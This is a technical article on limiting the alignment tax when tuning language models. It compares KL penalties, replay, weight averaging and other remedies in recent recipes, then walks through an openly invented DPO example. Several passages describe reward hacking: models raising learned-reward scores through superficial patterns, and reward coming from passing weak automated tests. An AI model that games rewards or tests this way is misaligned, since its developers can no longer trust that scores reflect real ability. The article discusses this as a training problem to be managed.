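Several recent recipes for reasoning and tool-using models drop the KL penalty, which earlier RLHF recipes combined with pretraining gradients. The newer recipes mostly reward answers that a program can check, so they are a poor guide to tuning with a learned reward. Averaging weights takes no extra training, while most other methods for reducing the alignment tax need a new run for every setting. A team tuning an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO can start with averaging and try other methods only if its measurements show they are needed.

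### What developers have disclosed

The InstructGPT, Qwen and InternLM2 papers all report the strength of their KL penalty. Two later recipes give similar detail. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to complete tasks by running terminal commands.

| Model | Reward | KL coefficient | Other protection for old skills | Published evidence for that protection |
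|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | learned | 0.02 | pretraining gradients, $\gamma=27.8$ | scores with and without it |
| Qwen (2023) | learned | 0.04 | pretraining gradients | a description without scores |
| InternLM2 (2024) | learned | 0.01 | pretraining loss, coefficient 0.5 | no comparison |
| GLM-5 (2026), reasoning stage | right or wrong | 0 | a final stage that imitates earlier checkpoints | no scores |
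| TMax-9B (2026) | automated tests | 0 | none described | not applicable |

GLM-5 went through supervised fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, tool use and general conversation. The team says it removed the KL penalty from the reasoning round. The formula for that round includes a setting called $\beta$ with a value of 2, which is unrelated to the KL penalty. The general round is the closest to preference tuning because part of its reward comes from learned models, but the team doesn't say whether that round used a KL penalty.

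The evidence for Moonshot AI's Kimi models is second-hand. Lambert reports that the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no KL penalty or reference model. The K3 launch post (Kimi, 2026) leaves training details to a separate technical report.

Developers of closed models disclose far less. OpenAI published InstructGPT's coefficients in 2022, but the documents now released with closed models mostly cover the finished model's capabilities and risks. Outsiders can't tell from them which remedies for the alignment tax the largest commercial models depend on.

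### Why recipes for reasoning and tool use drop the penalty

The GLM-5 team says it removed the KL term to speed up improvement. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows why the penalty could hold a model back on hard problems. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and $\beta=0.2$. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/0.2}$, or about 148. If the reference model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, the optimal policy solves it 60 percent of the time. If the reference model solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the optimal policy solves it only 1.5 percent of the time. The GLM-5 team chose mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved, and the optimal policy's success rate is lowest on such problems.

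The KL penalty is also less necessary when a program checks the answers, because such rewards, Lambert argues, are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models are. Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that on-policy training may also limit forgetting by itself. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with no penalty ($\beta=0$) in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes, while the distance from the reference model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control. A developer can log that distance without penalising the model for it.

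In training on long tasks, the software that generates responses and the software that updates the weights can give the same token different probabilities, and the responses may come from weights that are a few updates old. Lambert considers the resulting mismatch in probabilities, rather than distance from the starting model, the main cause of failure in long runs with tools. A KL penalty doesn't measure this mismatch, since both sets of probabilities can be close to the reference model's and still differ from each other.

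Both teams therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the training software and the generating software. GLM-5 drops a token if the ratio of the two probabilities is above 2 or below one half, while TMax drops it if they differ by more than 0.1. If the training software gives a token a probability of 0.09 and the generating software gives it 0.03, GLM-5 drops the token because the ratio is 3, but TMax keeps it because the difference is 0.06. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, GLM-5 keeps the token and TMax drops it. Neither rule keeps the model near its starting checkpoint over a whole run, so neither replaces the KL penalty as a protection for old skills.

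### The trade-off in TMax

Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B in runs of 500 steps, many of which collapsed after about 300. A small KL penalty made the collapse less severe but lowered the overall reward, so they set its coefficient $\beta$ to zero. They don't report the coefficient they tried or the reward curves for this comparison, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

They kept training stable in other ways. They computed the model's last layer at higher precision, sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8, and switched from GRPO to an algorithm with the masking rule above. They also tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and kept the best one. This probably made a KL penalty less valuable, because a team that can go back to step 300 loses little progress if training collapses at step 400.

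The comparison covers reward and stability, not the alignment tax. The model trained without a penalty improved on two tests outside its training tasks, though both were close to those tasks. In the first version of the paper, its score rose from 73.3 to 91.1 percent on competition mathematics and from 44.0 to 53.5 percent on fixing software bugs. Ivison and colleagues report no tests of translation, factual recall or ordinary conversation, and for the runs with a penalty they report no scores on skills the model already had.

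Some of the reward lost under the KL penalty could have come from passing weak tests rather than from better work. For a later version of the paper, the team used another language model to review the original 14,601 tasks. The model classified 76 percent as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 11 percent as giving away the answer. The team then repaired most of the tasks, but it had measured the effect of the KL penalty before the repairs.

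TMax reports that supervised training on two sets of terminal demonstrations lowered Qwen 3.5 9B's score on the easier terminal benchmark from 41.9 to 35.5 with one set and 31.3 with the other, although the same data helped the older Qwen 3 8B. Ivison and colleagues attribute the larger set's drop to the weak models that wrote many of its demonstrations. But the smaller set also lowered the score, and its demonstrations came from Qwen 3.6 27B, a stronger model than the one being trained. Ivison and colleagues skipped the supervised stage for Qwen 3.5, and a DPO user starting from a strong, finished chat model could consider doing the same.

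### How GLM-5 recovers earlier skills

The GLM-5 team found that training for one goal after another can wear away what the model learned earlier. Its remedy is a final stage called on-policy cross-stage distillation. The finished checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers. The current model answers prompts from each teacher's own training set, and every token $y_t$ it writes gets the score

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

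A token that the teacher finds more probable than the current model does gets a positive score and becomes more likely. Averaged over the tokens that the model would sample at a given position, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat A_t\big]=-\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}),$$

so this stage reduces a KL divergence of the same form as the penalty that the team removed earlier.

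This stage differs from the usual KL penalty in ways that should help. Its prompts come from the tasks on which the skills were learned, whereas a KL penalty compares the models only on the current tuning prompts. It has no competing reward, and it can use different teachers to restore different skills. It also needs only one response per prompt, because the teacher's probabilities replace the comparison between several responses.

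The GLM-5 team writes that the method recovers earlier skills quickly but gives no scores from before and after the stage, so outsiders can't tell how much the model had lost or how much it recovered.

### Why learned rewards are a different case

With a right-or-wrong reward, training stops pushing the model to change once it succeeds. In GRPO, for example, if all 32 responses to a prompt pass, their scores are equal and the prompt no longer affects the weights. A reward model's graded scores rarely tie, so training keeps favoring responses that score a tenth of a point higher, even if people wouldn't notice the difference.

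In the general round, the GLM-5 team combines rewards from fixed rules, reward models and language models that act as judges. It warns that the reward models are "more susceptible to reward hacking", where the model being trained raises its score through superficial patterns. The judges resist this better but give noisier scores.

Automated tests can also be faulty, as the weak ones in TMax show. But a developer can read and repair a faulty test, which is much harder to do with an error in a reward model's weights.

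A DPO user can't copy these recipes exactly, because at $\beta=0$ the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or about 0.69, for every pair. The loss no longer depends on the model, so the model learns nothing.

### What each method costs

The table compares the main remedies with ordinary PPO or DPO. "Train" means each new setting needs a full training run and then an evaluation.

| Method | Extra memory | Extra training tokens | Pretraining data | Each new setting | Settings to tune |
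|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in PPO | reference model | none | no | train | $\beta$ or a target distance |
| $\beta$ in DPO | reference model or its stored probabilities | none | no | train | $\beta$ |
| PPO-ptx | none | 8 passages per episode in InstructGPT | yes, or a substitute | train | $\gamma$, amount of text |
| Replay | none, or the reference model for a KL loss | 0.25 to 4 per new token in Lin and colleagues' tests | no, if $\theta_0$ writes the text | train | $\lambda$, amount and source of text |
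| Retention term | none | none | no | train | $\mu$ |
| Weight averaging | none | none | no | evaluate only | $\alpha$ |
| WARP | moving average of the weights | about 5 times an ordinary run after three iterations | no | train | number of runs, $\eta$, update rate, $\beta$ |
| Online merging optimizers | the stored SFT change | none | no, but needs the pretrained weights | train | $\omega$, $p$, $\beta$ |
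| LoRA | less than full fine-tuning | none | no | train | rank, layers, learning rate |
| Gradient projection | one direction per reference set | repeated passes over the reference sets | no | train | reference sets, update interval |
| Pair selection | none | fewer than usual | no | train | share of pairs kept, scoring rule |

Memory is rarely the deciding factor for an 8-billion-parameter model. Full fine-tuning with Adam typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, or 128 GB before counting memory for the text being processed. A frozen reference model at 16 bits per weight adds 16 GB, or an eighth more. At the same precision, the stored change for an online merging optimizer takes another 16 GB, and so does each direction for gradient projection.

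DPO users can run the reference model over their preference pairs once, store the probabilities and unload the model, because the pairs don't change during training. PPO generates new responses throughout training, so the reference model has to stay loaded. LoRA needs no separate copy of the reference model if the adapter starts from $\theta_0$, because switching the adapter off gives back the original model.

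Tuning a model again usually takes much more compute than evaluating it again. A sweep over five values of $\lambda$ with three random seeds each takes 15 training runs, while a sweep over five values of $\alpha$ with three seeds takes three training runs and 15 evaluations. The evaluations still add to the total cost, especially if people or a paid judge have to compare responses.

### A worked decision

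Suppose a team downloads an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters, $\theta_0$, and wants to make it more helpful to its customers. The team has 40,000 preference pairs and no pretraining data. After tuning, judges should prefer the new model to $\theta_0$ on at least 61 percent of held-out prompts. The team also uses the model to translate customer letters from French and will accept a loss of at most 1 BLEU point, from 32.0 to 31.0. The numbers in this example are invented.

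| Model | Win rate against $\theta_0$ (%) | BLEU | BLEU of a plain average with the same win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_0$ | 50.0 | 32.0 | |
| DPO | 64.0 | 27.0 | |
| DPO averaged with $\theta_0$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 61.8 | 30.2 | |
| DPO averaged with $\theta_0$, $\alpha=0.4$ | 59.0 | 31.2 | |
| DPO at half the learning rate | 61.9 | 30.4 | 30.1 |
| DPO without the fifth of pairs with the largest margins | 63.2 | 29.0 | 29.1 |
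| DPO without a random fifth | 63.1 | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| DPO with replay | 62.8 | 30.8 | 29.5 |
| DPO with replay, then averaged, $\alpha=0.8$ | 62.3 | 31.2 | 29.9 |

The team first checks that the 5-point drop in BLEU is real. It runs plain DPO with three seeds, whose scores differ by about 0.5, and reads some of the translations to make sure the drop isn't just from the model adding a friendly introduction. It also tries a few worked examples in the prompt. If those had closed the gap, the team could have kept them in its translation prompt and stopped there, but they barely help.

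The team tries averaging next because it already has both checkpoints. It tests several values of $\alpha$, but none meets both requirements. The translations are too poor at 0.6, and the win rate is too low at 0.4, which justifies another training run. Large jumps in score between neighbouring values of $\alpha$ would also be a bad sign, because the best value might then have scored highest by chance. The team can still use the curve from the averages to judge everything else.

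The easiest change to the training itself is a lower learning rate. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports that, in its distillation experiments, the learning rate affected forgetting more than whether the model learned from its own responses did. This seems hard to reconcile with the results of Shenfeld and colleagues, and neither group tested DPO, but trying a lower rate takes only one run. In this example, the lower rate scores 0.3 points higher than a plain average with the same win rate. That gain is smaller than the difference between seeds, so the model has mostly just learned less. A higher $\beta$ could fail in the same way, and the same comparison would reveal it.

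The team then drops the 20% of its pairs with the largest margins under $\theta_0$. This works no better than dropping a random 20%, and both runs fall slightly below the averaging curve. If the data contains harmful pairs, this filter doesn't remove them. If the filtered run had clearly beaten the random one, the team would have kept the filter and averaged again.

Replay is more work, so the team tries it only after the easier steps have fallen short. The team samples general text from $\theta_0$ with an empty prompt and adds $\theta_0$'s own translations of several thousand French sentences. The French sentences need no human translations, but they must not overlap with the test. The team replays all this text with the KL loss. At the same win rate, replay beats plain averaging by 1.3 BLEU points, and the gain holds with two more seeds. Averaging the new model with $\theta_0$ then meets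 both requirements. The search has taken nine training runs, including three for the first measurement. Before releasing the model, the team tests it once on new letters and prompts and runs its usual safety tests.

If replay hadn't worked, the training log would have helped in finding the cause. A rising KL loss on held-out replay text suggests that $\lambda$ is too low. If that loss stays flat while translation still gets worse, the replay text probably doesn't cover translation. If the win rate drops and BLEU doesn't recover, replay is interfering with preference learning, and more of it won't help.

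The retention term has no fixed place in this order. The team tracks the probability of the preferred responses from the first run and adds the term only if that probability falls sharply and the model's own answers get worse.

Gradient projection and repeated merging come last because they require changes to the training code and the evidence for them comes mostly from the teams that proposed them. Before trying either, the team could ask whether a 59 percent win rate is enough, since an averaged model it already has meets the translation target at that win rate.
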